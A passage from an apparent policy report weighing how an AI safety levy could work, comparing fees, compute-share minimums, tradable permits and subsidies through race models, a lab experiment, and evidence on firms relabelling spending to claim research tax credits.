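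The two-stage rule, a trial followed by approval or withdrawal, does better because the regulator caps the size of the trial. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the one that is best for society, so each chooses the largest trial allowed, and the regulator gets the right size without knowing what anyone believes.

This result counts specifically against a tax with a constant rate per licence sold. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax that jumps suddenly, confiscating the revenue of a developer that departs from the efficient choice, would work as well as the two-stage rule. They also treat society's beliefs as the correct ones for judging the outcome, so a regulator that is badly wrong about the risk would do damage with either instrument.

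A more serious limitation for frontier AI is the theoretical model's assumption that withdrawing a system ends its effects. Nobody can withdraw an AI model that thieves have copied, and a trial could cause the disaster. The authority would therefore need to inspect A's safeguards before training starts, as well as before release. The result is still a good reason to keep a power to refuse release alongside the levy. A fee on training can make A more cautious about starting a risky run, but it can't reflect what A and the authority learn from testing the finished AI model.

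### Prices against quantities

Even if everyone agreed about the danger, the authority might not know how much it costs a developer to reduce it. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman studied whether a planner facing this problem should set a price or a quantity. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, he found that setting a quantity works better when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits, because a small error in the price then causes a large and harmful error in the quantity.

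Suppose the cost of cutting a further point of risk starts at zero and rises by $10 million with each point already cut. The authority expects the best cut to be four points, where a further point would cost $40 million and be worth $40 million. It can charge $40 million a point or order a cut of four points. The developer then finds that each point costs either $20 million more or $20 million less than expected. Under the charge, it cuts two points if costs are high and six if they are low, whereas under the order it cuts four in both cases.

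If every point is worth $40 million to society, the charge gives the best result in both cases and the order wastes $20 million. Now suppose the first few points matter a great deal and later ones very little, so that the value of a further point falls by $40 million with each one cut. The best cuts are then 3.6 points and 4.4 points. The charge wastes $64 million, because two points are far too few and six are too many, while the order wastes only $4 million. In general, the advantage of a charge over an order in this example is

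σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2 × c²)

where c is how fast the marginal cost rises, b is how fast the marginal benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of the cost error. With c at 10 and σ² at 400, the advantage is $20 million when b is zero and minus $60 million when b is 40.

Some safety measures for frontier training seem to fit the case with steep benefits. Security that falls just short of keeping out a foreign intelligence service may do almost nothing to stop it from stealing the model, so the authority should set a minimum level of security. Extra hours of testing or monitoring probably bring a gradual benefit, so a charge works better there because it lets developers do more where it costs them less. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't favor either a minimum or a charge unless harm and cost rise and fall together, because the authority has to use the same harm estimate to set either one.

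### A minimum share of compute for safety research

The AI Futures Project favours a quantity rule. Gan describes its plan as requiring developers to devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and to transparent safety research. The plan would also limit the model used for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk. Gan cites two precedents. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, and Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

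Gan models a developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 45% serving customers and 5% in safety research. Half of its safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so the speed of learning, relative to the start, is

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share to 10% raises the speed by about a fifth. With a constant share of 14.8%, taken entirely from customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the period. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers the probability further, to 51%. In the lower case, it falls from 25% to 14% with early spending. Gan presents these figures as consequences of the AI Futures Project's risk judgments, not as estimates of the actual danger.

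Such a share would cost far more than the fees in the table. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first nine months of 2026, one percentage point of compute costs about $190 million, so going from 5% to 14.8% would cost more than $1.8 billion over the nine months, about 18 times the fee based on expected harm. The rule would also keep pace with the industry because the required amount rises as the stock of compute grows, whereas somebody has to keep raising a fee set in dollars.

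On the other hand, a minimum share of compute for safety requires the same of careless Developer A as of careful Developer B, so it gives neither a reason to make its next run safer. Developers can't pay outside testers' salaries with compute, and they may relabel some of their ordinary research as safety research to meet the minimum. Gan notes that outsiders can measure compute and cloud companies can tell training from running a finished model, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research. The authority could combine the two approaches by charging for any shortfall. With a minimum of 10%, a developer that devoted 6% of a $1 billion compute budget to safety would owe $40 million.

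Gan's model also has implications for who should bear the cost of a levy. Taking compute from capability research delays better models, but it also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of danger. In the baseline, taking compute from capability research is cheaper than taking it from customers if less than 63.5% of compute can serve customers once the capability research is finished. It is cheaper in every case if capability research takes up more than about 64% of compute at the start. Gan thinks Anthropic's accounts put capability research above that threshold. The evidence is less clear, because the higher estimate of the customers' share, 38%, leaves only 62% for everything else. Still, it gives some support to charging for training rather than for use.

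The timing of the levy also matters. In the best customer-funded plan that Gan finds, more than a third of all compute goes to safety at first and the share then falls, because early knowledge reduces every later risk. A levy that collects money when a run ends and pays it out a year later would delay safety spending. Provisional bills at the start of training would shorten the delay.

### Tradable permits

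With permits, the authority fixes the total amount of risk and lets developers set the price by trading. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a market for AI computation. Its aims are to save energy and help smaller companies compete, not to prevent catastrophes, but a designer could adapt the idea. One permit might cover one point above the benchmark on a run of 10^26 operations. Developer A would need three, and with a private gain of $60 million it would pay up to $20 million for each. An auction would therefore reveal something about the private gain, which the authority can't observe directly.

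An auction would also raise money for safety work, but Bornstein and Bedi report that many leading emissions markets give permits away, partly to stop companies from moving abroad. Under "grandfathering", each company receives permits for a fraction of its past emissions. If the fraction were 90%, a developer that had used ten points of risk would get nine permits, while one that had used two would get 1.8, so the scheme would reward past recklessness. "Benchmarking" bases the allocation on current output and an efficiency standard, such as the efficiency of the best tenth of producers. A safety version would resemble a feebate, because developers that beat the standard would have permits to sell and the others would have to buy them. Payments would match receipts, since every purchase is also a sale, but the sellers would not have to spend the money on safety.

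The permit market would have very few traders. A rich developer could buy permits to keep a rival from training, or use the whole industry's supply on one extremely dangerous run. The authority would have to limit how many permits a developer could hold and how many it could use on a single run, and the second limit would in effect be a safety standard.

Bornstein and Bedi also suggest a deposit that a developer gets back, with interest, if its model has caused no safety problems after a set period. This addresses the risk that a developer has no money left when the damage occurs. But an optimistic developer would expect to get the deposit back, so it would be no more careful than under a tax on actual harm. The fund also couldn't safely spend the deposits, because it might have to return them.

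### Whether paying counts as permission

A developer that has paid the levy on a high-risk run may feel entitled to the run. A's managers might previously have worried about what the public or a court would think of their weak security, but now they can reply that they paid $30 million. The fee could then lead to more risk-taking than no fee would, particularly if it is well below the private gain.

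This mistake is manageable when the harm is reversible, because the authority can see what happened and raise the fee the next year. If the harm is irreversible, the authority may not get that chance. Suppose developers pay $30 million per run for 200 runs like A's over a decade. The fund collects $6 billion, but the runs together carry about a 2% chance of the trillion-dollar disaster, an expected loss of nearly $20 billion. If the disaster happens, the fund can't undo it and will already have spent most of the money.

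Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that taxes should complement other rules on AI, not replace them. They think some harms may be unsuitable for taxation, particularly violations of rights such as privacy loss and discrimination. It seems reasonable to put irreversible catastrophes in the same group, at least where the risk is large.

The designer can answer much of the objection by charging the fee only on runs that meet a binding minimum standard. Suppose the law forbids any run with a score above 7. A can't go ahead with a score of 8, whatever it offers to pay. If it improves the run to 7, it may proceed, but it pays for the two points above the benchmark, which gives it a reason to improve further that a standard alone would not. The harm estimate also matters less, because the authority no longer has to put a price on the most dangerous runs. The law should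 state that payment is no defence if a developer breaks the standard or causes harm through negligence.

A standard still needs good measurement. The same assessor produces the score, and a one-point error near the limit now decides whether a run can happen. A standard also creates a conflict of interest, since the fund earns money from a run that scores 7 but nothing from a forbidden run. Faivre and Cen see paying for oversight as one of the main reasons to tax AI, and a levy could well pay for the inspectors. But an agency whose budget grew with the number of risky runs would have a reason to set the limit at 8, so a body that doesn't depend on the fees should set it.

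## Predicting how rival developers respond

So far, Developer A's private gain from the high-risk course has been a fixed $60 million. In a race, that gain depends on what rivals do and on how much a developer loses by coming second. Suppose A and an equally capable rival are racing to release a new model, and being first is worth $300 million. (The figures in the worked examples are again invented.) If they take the same course, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one takes the high-risk course, its chance rises to 70%. Taking the high-risk course therefore adds 20 percentage points to a developer's chance, worth $60 million, whatever the other does. Both take it, and each has the same 50% chance as if both had been careful.

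A fee of $50 million on the high-risk course changes neither decision and leaves both developers $50 million poorer. A fee of $61 million makes both of them choose the safe course. Neither then pays anything, and each still has an even chance of winning, so both should prefer the higher fee.

This result is easy to upset. If the value of being first doubles, so does the private gain, and the $61 million fee stops working even though the run is no more dangerous. If the rival is abroad and pays nothing, the fee still makes A careful, but A's chance of winning drops to 30%. And if a safety subsidy frees up money that a developer spends on going faster, its rivals have more reason to cut corners.

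Developers seem to reason this way. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

### Sanctions and rewards between rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between pairs of developers from a larger population. In each round, a developer works either safely, at a small cost, or unsafely, at no cost and s times as fast. The two share a little income every round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. A winner that has worked unsafely loses everything with probability p. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy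 earns more, so the model doesn't require them to foresee their rivals' choices.

In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and a safe developer needs about 100 rounds to reach it. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and p is 60%, the average earnings per round, ignoring the small sums, are as follows:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 60 | 30 |

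Two safe developers earn 50 each, and two unsafe ones earn 30 each. But if a developer meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often, it earns an average of 45 by working unsafely and 25 by working safely, so unsafe work spreads. In general, when p is above 1 − 1/s, developers are better off as a group if they all work safely, but they settle on safe work only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers don't settle on safe work even though it would leave them better off as a group, a dilemma that regulation could solve.

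Han and colleagues then let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research with it. Safe developers can instead speed up a safe rival by lending it staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

Sanctions reduce unsafe work across much of the dilemma range, even when they slow the sanctioning developer as much as its target. Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. Few developers keep giving them, because a safe developer that accepts help without offering any does better. Rewards beat sanctions only when they slow the giver a lot but are very effective, for example when a developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to its rival's.

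When the risk p is below 33%, developers as a group earn more from fast, unsafe work, and powerful sanctions that take little to impose can suppress that work. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and find that rewards don't cause it. They therefore suggest rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when it is clearly very dangerous.

This advice relies on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the unsafe developer, which loses its winnings. Under that assumption, the only harm from over-regulation is that developers earn less. If a disaster would also cost outsiders a trillion dollars, the expected losses from unsafe work could exceed the gains even at a probability of disaster far below 33%. The case against sanctions is therefore weaker for frontier training than in the model.

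A levy also takes money instead of speed, so a developer with plenty of cash can pay it without slowing down. Han and colleagues don't study money fees, but the table allows a rough calculation. A fee of just over 20 per round on unsafe work would give safe work a higher average payoff against an even mix of rivals. If a safe developer receives the fee that its unsafe rival pays, just over 13 is enough, because each payment lowers the rival's payoff and raises its own. When both are unsafe, nobody qualifies for the refund, and the money can go to outside research. A refund that the safe developer must spend on extra safety work is worth less to it than cash, so the fee would have to be between those two figures.

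### How to pay the assessors

Both calculations assume that somebody can tell safe work from unsafe work. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, add private regulators to the race and ask how the government should pay them. A regulator can do good testing, which costs it 1 unit of profit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, or cheap testing, which catches nothing. The companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how to behave.

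Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch. Good testing deters unsafe work, so the regulators have nobody to catch and earn no bounty. They then go back to cheap testing, and the companies go back to unsafe work. If the government instead pays every regulator 1.2 and takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company, many regulators keep up good testing, because they earn the payment by deterring unsafe work as well as by detecting it.

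Assessors for a levy shouldn't earn a share of the fees that result from their scores. A steady payment works better, but only if the government eventually discovers what an assessor missed. That may be realistic for sloppy security, which a later inspection can reveal, but it is much less realistic for a hidden model flaw that comes to light only when it causes a disaster.

### When dearer compute makes training safer

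A levy on all training compute is much like a rise in its price. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model what such a rise does to safety in a race. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves each result. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize of 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, nobody receives the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

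When the developers are identical, more expensive compute raises safety if θ is greater than α/β, and otherwise lowers it. If α and β are both ½, the threshold is 1. Suppose a developer quadruples the compute it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster halve, because the gain in performance does more harm than the extra safety work does good. If θ is 0, the odds double. A price rise leads developers to use less compute for both, so it raises safety when θ is 2 and lowers it when θ is 0.

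Nobody knows the value of θ for catastrophic risks. Jensen and co-authors cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, but polite refusals are a poor guide to whether a much more capable system would stay under control. The effect of a levy need not depend so heavily on θ. In the model, compute has the same price whether developers use it for performance or safety, but a levy can exempt safety work or charge less for a run with good safeguards. Developers then have less reason to respond to a higher charge by cutting safety.

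### Why helping the careful developer can backfire

Jensen and co-authors also consider cheaper compute for only one developer. If the discount is large enough, safety becomes almost certain because the rival can no longer compete. Assuming that performance is valuable only for winning, the favoured developer then has little to gain from more of it and can spend freely on safety. A small discount can reduce safety, because it gives one developer a slight lead and the other may try to close the gap by neglecting safety.

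It seems natural to subsidize the developer that takes safety more seriously, because it would spend more of the money on safety than its rival would. In the model, a cautious developer is one that believes safety is expensive to achieve, meaning that it believes A is low. Suppose the true value of A is 10, and one developer knows this while its rival believes A is far higher. The rival thinks a little safety work is enough, so cheap compute would mostly help it build a more powerful and more dangerous system.

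That result holds reliably only if the two developers' beliefs are very far apart and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the rival is only slightly too optimistic, it can be safer to subsidise the rival. Subsidising the cautious developer makes the optimist cut corners on safety to catch up. If the optimist gets the subsidy instead, it is under less pressure, and the cautious developer won't respond as recklessly as the optimist would have. This reversal is even more common if caution is measured by how bad a developer thinks a disaster would be.

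The model has no closed-form solution, so Jensen and co-authors computed the outcome for many combinations of parameter values. Their claims describe patterns in those results and are not proven. The size of the advantage also matters. In the examples with one favoured developer, that developer pays half as much for compute as its rival, a far larger advantage than a $30 million refund would give a company that spends billions.

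A refund that rewards safe conduct avoids part of the problem. In the plain-language summary of this research, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen says that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, and that conditional payments, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are probably much better. The careless developer can then get the discount too, by becoming careful. But if it fails the audit, the subsidy still puts it further behind, and it is just as tempted to catch up by taking risks.

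### Why a tax doesn't stop early release

Qi instead studies when to release a finished model. His preprint hasn't been peer-reviewed, and he labels it preliminary and incomplete. In his setup, two companies start at the same time, and longer development makes their models better and safer, with diminishing returns. The first to release gets a fixed market share of more than half, however short its lead. Each company weighs a better product against delayed revenue and the risk that its rival will release first.

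One of Qi's examples shows how large that danger can be. Quality after t years is 1 − e^(−γt), which approaches a ceiling of 1. With γ at 1 and future profits discounted at 10% a year, a company without rivals would wait about 2.4 years and release at 91% of the ceiling. If there are two companies and the first to release gets 60% of the market, they release after about 0.7 years, at 51% of the ceiling. The socially optimal release date is later than the competitive one because the companies ignore the harm an immature model does to others.

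A tax equal to that harm makes waiting more attractive, but according to Qi it can't remove the incentive to go first. The tax changes gradually with the release date, so a company that releases a day before a planned joint release pays almost exactly the same tax. Its model is also almost exactly as good, yet its market share rises from 50% to 60%.

Combining the tax with a minimum quality standard reaches the optimum, but Qi also proves that the right standard reaches it alone. Adding a levy to that standard therefore needs a justification from outside his model, for instance that the authority doesn't know the right standard or wants to reward developers that exceed it. The standard must also apply to the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak standard for the companies that adapt a model, with none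 for its original developer, can reduce safety because the developer leaves the safety work to them.

Qi's most surprising result is that a company that must stop work on its model during a review submits the model earlier, to protect its place in the queue. In the example above, a three-month review leaves the release date unchanged but reduces quality from 51% to about 37% of the ceiling. A levy could have the same effect if assessors took months to score a frozen version and the order of submission decided the order of release. This would not happen if developers could improve safety during the review and assessors scored the version they released.

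### Kapelko's fund for alignment research

Every scheme so far needs an authority with the power to make developers pay. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a fund that developers would join voluntarily. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) An intermediary arranges deals in which laboratories share compute, data or research results. It charges a fee for each deal and spends the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The paper presents a single author's theoretical model, with no data or test of the mechanism.

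Kapelko starts from a 2025 model by Tan, in which each laboratory decides when its technology is valuable enough to deploy. A disaster would cost the leader and the follower the same amount, so it makes no difference to whether a laboratory would rather lead or follow. Going first becomes attractive once the technology's value exceeds

I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π)

where I is the cost of deployment, S is the follower's share of the value, and π is the probability that deployment is safe. For the leader to break even, the value must exceed

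(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ ((1 − S) × π)

where D is the loss in a disaster. Take a deployment cost of $100 billion, a follower's share of 20%, a disaster costing $500 billion and an 86% chance of safety. Laboratories then race to deploy once the technology is worth about $193 billion, although the winner can expect to lose money until it is worth about $242 billion. Tan calls the gap between these two values the "Suicide Region". It closes if research raises the chance of safety to about 93%.

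Sharing resources makes laboratories more valuable, but it also brings deployment closer and leaves less time for safety research. Kapelko's fee is meant to equal the expected harm from this lost time:

fee = λ × e^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1) ÷ μ

Here λ is the rate at which safety research makes deployment safer, and τ is the time that laboratories spend on it before deployment. A deal multiplies the value of each of two equal laboratories by k, and that value normally grows at rate μ. In the example, λ is 0.5 a year and τ is four years, which gives the 86% chance of safety. Each lost year reduces that chance by about 6.8 percentage points. If a deal adds 1% to each laboratory's value, and that value normally grows by 40% a year, the deal saves the two laboratories 0.05 years in total. The fee is therefore about $1.7 billion.

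### Would laboratories join?

For laboratories to take part, three conditions have to hold:

- The fee must be less than their combined gain from the deal.
- It must also be less than it would cost them to arrange the deal without the intermediary.
- Each laboratory's saving from going behind the intermediary's back must be worth less than the future deals from which it would be excluded.

Kapelko says the conditions on gains and exclusion hold by a wide margin for large laboratories and moderate fees, but doesn't show that the formula produces a moderate fee. For two laboratories worth $120 billion each, the deal gains them $2.4 billion and the fee is $1.7 billion, so they would accept. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion instead of $500 billion, the fee doubles to $3.4 billion and they turn the deal down. That may be the right outcome, since the deal would do more harm than good, but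 the fund gets nothing. The scheme therefore attracts laboratories most easily when a disaster would cost the least.

The condition on arranging costs looks harder to meet. In the $500 billion case, the laboratories would make the deal themselves unless finding compatible assets, writing the contract and checking that both sides keep to it cost them more than $1.7 billion. Exclusion is also a serious threat only if an excluded laboratory can't keep making private deals. A compulsory levy on training avoids these difficulties, but a government has to impose it.

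### Research that speeds up the race

Even a well-funded scheme fails if its research mostly makes AI more capable. Kapelko gives the funded work a score, ρ, between 0 and 1, according to how closely its results track general capabilities. A score of 0 means that the work improves only safety. For more funding to let safety win the race against capabilities, the score must satisfy

ρ < (τ × Γ × α) ÷ (τ × Γ × α + L × κ)

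where α is the safety gained per dollar, κ is the acceleration in capabilities per dollar, Γ measures how far laboratories still are from the point at which they race to deploy, and L measures how much safety progress is needed. Both Γ and L are logarithms. If τ × α equals κ, L is 2.7 (its value in the $500 billion example) and the laboratories' value has to double before the race begins, the limit is about 0.20. If their value has to grow eightfold, the limit is about 0.43.

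Above the limit, more money doesn't help, because each extra dollar brings the race forward by more than it advances safety. Kapelko finds that even below the limit, in a stricter version of the model that counts safety progress as it accumulates, any leakage into capabilities eventually outweighs the benefit if the fund keeps growing. The same danger applies to a compulsory levy, wherever its money comes from, so the fund needs a way to tell safety work from capability work.

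The limit is looser when the fund starts early, but laboratories are worth less then and gain less from each deal. The fee formula doesn't account for this because it leaves out the laboratories' value, although Kapelko later argues that the fee would rise with that value.

Kapelko concedes that some leakage is unavoidable, but replies that today's alignment funding has the same problem, so the fund would be no worse than what already exists. However, charities that pay for alignment research don't also arrange deals that help laboratories build AI faster. If the research leaks badly, Kapelko's fund speeds up the race through both the deals that bring in its money and the research it pays for.

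### An experiment with an imaginary race

All these models rely on assumptions about how developers behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed people making the choices. They recruited participants online and analysed the decisions of 338, who played in pairs as companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2.

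The winner could also lose all its earnings from the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, in a plan registered before the experiment, that players would choose Unsafe less often in the 90% group than in the 60% group. But the averages were nearly the same, at 56.4% and 55.8%, a difference of less than 0.03 standard deviations.

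In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the average was 64.0%, about a third of a standard deviation above the averages in the other two groups. The difference was only just statistically significant. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either.

The other player's choices did seem to matter. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. The analysis was unplanned, and part of the pattern may reflect pairs in which both players liked taking risks from the start. In another model, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

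The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that players take more risks when they fall behind, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the player was estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead. Companies could plausibly take more risks when they fall behind, but this experiment doesn't establish that they do.

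The experiment also did not test a fee or a subsidy. The nearest equivalent is the risk of losing everything, and raising it from 60% to 90% had little effect. This may be because, in a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice won the whole bonus instead of half. That choice added 10 percentage points to the risk of losing everything in the 90% group and just under 7 in the 60% group, so it was well worth taking in both. This resembles Qi's problem with smooth taxes, where a charge that grows gradually with bad conduct does little when a tiny lead wins a large prize.

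The results don't support much more than this about real companies. The players were individuals with a few pounds at stake, facing one opponent for about ten rounds, and their unsafe choices could hurt only themselves. A frontier developer has a board, lawyers, several rivals and years to plan. Every group also faced the same competition, so the results can't show how much less risk people would have taken without a race. Still, if companies copy each other's risk-taking even half as readily as the players seemed to, a levy should make it easy for each developer to see that its rivals are paying and complying too.

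### What the models imply for a levy

| Model | Fee | Subsidy | Assumption to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Use it when the risk is clearly high | Prefer it when the risk is unknown, if it adds more speed than it costs | A disaster hurts only the unsafe developer |
| Bova and colleagues | Don't give assessors a share | Pay assessors steadily, and take the money back if they miss something | The government finds out what they missed |
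| Jensen | Charge for compute if safety gets much harder as performance improves | Beware of small subsidies to one developer; attach safety conditions | Performance matters only for winning |
| Qi | Add a minimum standard | Not modelled | Even a tiny lead wins a larger share of the market |
| Kapelko | Set it equal to the harm from faster development | Fund only research that adds little to capabilities | Laboratories can't cheaply arrange deals themselves |

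## Deciding what safety work is paid for and checking it

Developer B gets $30 million on condition that it spends the money on safety work, so somebody has to decide what counts. The fund can pay for inputs, such as researchers' salaries, computing time or specific precautions. It can also pay for results, such as a good audit or test score, or pay outside researchers for work that every developer can use.

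| What the fund pays for | What it buys | Who checks | How a recipient could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and compute | Working hours and chip time | Accountants, with technical auditors who can read project records | Describe capability work as safety work |
| Listed measures | Particular precautions, such as making two people approve any copying of a model | Inspectors | Pick the cheapest items, or adopt them only on paper |
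| Audit or test scores | Good performance on the chosen measure | Independent testers | Train the model for the test |
| Outside research | Findings that all developers can use | Expert reviewers | Promise too much, or steer grants to friends |

### Whether the work would have happened anyway

"Additionality" is the extent to which a subsidy produces work that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose a developer spends $400 million a year on safety and raises this to $500 million when the fund starts paying a 25% subsidy. (The figures in this and the other worked examples are invented.) The fund could subsidise all of the spending or only the increase.

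| What the subsidy covers | Payment | Cost per added dollar if the subsidy caused the whole increase | Cost per added dollar if spending would have reached $460 million anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $500 million | $125 million | $1.25 | $3.13 |
| Only the $100 million increase | $25 million | $0.25 | $0.63 |

Subsidising all safety work, rather than only the work added because of the subsidy, costs five times as much for the same added work. The fund would pay $1.25 for each added dollar of work, so spending $125 million would add only $100 million. It would do better to buy $125 million of research from somebody else.

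Requiring the developer to spend the money on safety doesn't solve this. If B already spends $400 million on safety, it can put the fund's $30 million towards salaries it was going to pay anyway, and spend the $30 million this frees on training a bigger model. The requirement changes B's behaviour only if it forces B to increase its total safety spending.

ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* deals with this by giving its 25% credit only to developers that spend more than in the previous year. The wording doesn't make clear whether the credit would cover all the spending or only the increase. If it covers everything, a developer that goes from $400 million to $401 million gets a credit of just over $100 million for $1 million of extra research.

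If the credit covers only the increase, it gives little to a developer that permanently raises its spending. The move from $400 million to $500 million earns $25 million in the first year, then nothing, because $500 million becomes the new baseline. Over the ten years of ARI's proposed credit, the developer would receive $25 million for an extra $1 billion of research. A second developer could alternate between $600 million and $400 million, spend the same total, and collect $50 million in each of the five high years. If it can move bills from one year to the next, it might not even have to change its research.

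A baseline fixed in advance removes the reward for alternating. With a permanent baseline of $400 million, each of these developers would collect $250 million over the ten years. The authority should take the baseline from years before it announces the scheme, since developers would otherwise have a reason to delay safety work until the scheme starts.

However, a fixed baseline soon becomes too low in a fast-growing industry. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure more than quadrupled over the first nine months of 2026. If safety spending only kept pace with such growth, most of it would count as new investment. The baseline could instead be a share of the developer's research budget. If safety took 5% of an $8 billion budget before the scheme, the baseline would rise from $400 million to $500 million when the budget reached $10 billion, and the developer would receive no subsidy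 for keeping pace. Auditors would then have to check the whole research budget, because a developer could lower its baseline by recording capability research as something else.

### Relabelled spending

The fund should pay for staff and compute only after the developer has used them. OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to its safety team, but Arbel (2026) says in *Catalytic Regulation* that the team received 1% to 2%. ARI says the company disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

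Records of use don't determine what counts as safety. ARI's credit would cover eight areas: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. A developer could plausibly claim the cost of complying with privacy law or of making its chatbot easier to work with. Such work may be worth doing, but customers and existing laws already give the developer reasons to do it.

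Arbel, defending the research credit in Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's tax plan, takes the objection seriously but thinks the danger is small. He argues that developers already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes for diverting a modest safety subsidy. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that developers will spend safety money on more capability research. It is a weaker answer to relabelling, which needs no elaborate scheme because the finance department can put researchers' salaries under a different heading without any change in their work.

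China's InnoCom programme provides evidence on how much firms relabel other spending as research. From 2008, it cut the income tax rate from 25% to 15% for firms that reported enough research and development. The threshold was 6% of sales for small firms, 4% for medium firms and 3% for large firms. A large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 29 million could save about 10 million in tax by reporting 1 million more of research.

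Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Many firms reported research spending just above the threshold that qualified firms of their size for the tax cut. Among firms close enough to the threshold to respond, the tax cut raised reported research spending in 2011 by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium firms and 10% for small firms.

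Some of the increase in reported research was relabelled spending. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, so a firm can easily move office costs or managers' salaries into the research line. Chen and colleagues found that firms' other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the thresholds where reported research jumped. For large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

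Chen and colleagues then fitted a model of firms' decisions to the data on large firms, and estimated that 24.2% of the research spending these firms reported was other spending relabelled as research. The share ranged from 4.3% for a firm at the 10th percentile to 42.3% for one at the 90th, and firms with few good research opportunities relabelled the most. The programme also raised the median participating firm's real research spending by 16.4%.

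These figures are inferred from accounts, without direct evidence of relabelling. Part of the drop could come from firms that actually moved money into research or began to keep better books. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, their other estimates barely changed. But Chinese manufacturers in 2011 differ greatly from frontier AI developers, so 24.2% isn't a forecast for an AI levy.

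Their analysis of a credit on spending above a baseline carries over more easily, because it is mostly arithmetic. Leaving out corporate tax, each dollar of real extra research costs the fund

s × [1 + (δ ÷ (1 − δ)) × (D ÷ (D − D₀))]

where s is the subsidy rate, δ is the relabelled share of reported spending, D is real spending with the subsidy and D₀ is what the developer would have spent without it. The table applies this to the developer that reports an increase from $400 million to $500 million and collects $25 million.

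| Share of the $500 million relabelled | Real spending | Real increase | Cost per real added dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $100 million | $0.25 |
| 10% | $450 million | $50 million | $0.50 |
| 18% | $410 million | $10 million | $2.50 |
| 20% | $400 million | None | The $25 million buys nothing |

Modest relabelling can therefore cancel the whole increase. At the Chinese average of 24.2%, the developer would do $379 million of real safety work, less than before the subsidy. Subsidising all $500 million would still be worse, because it would cost five times as much in every row.

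Chen and colleagues estimate that firms in China relabel 24% of what they report. In their simulations, a threshold like InnoCom's does better than an ordinary credit at that rate, but worse if firms relabel less than about 14%. A credit open to every firm leaves the tax office with fewer auditors per firm, which makes relabelling easier. An AI levy covers only a handful of companies, so the authority could keep an auditor at each of them, which weakens the case for an all-or-nothing threshold.

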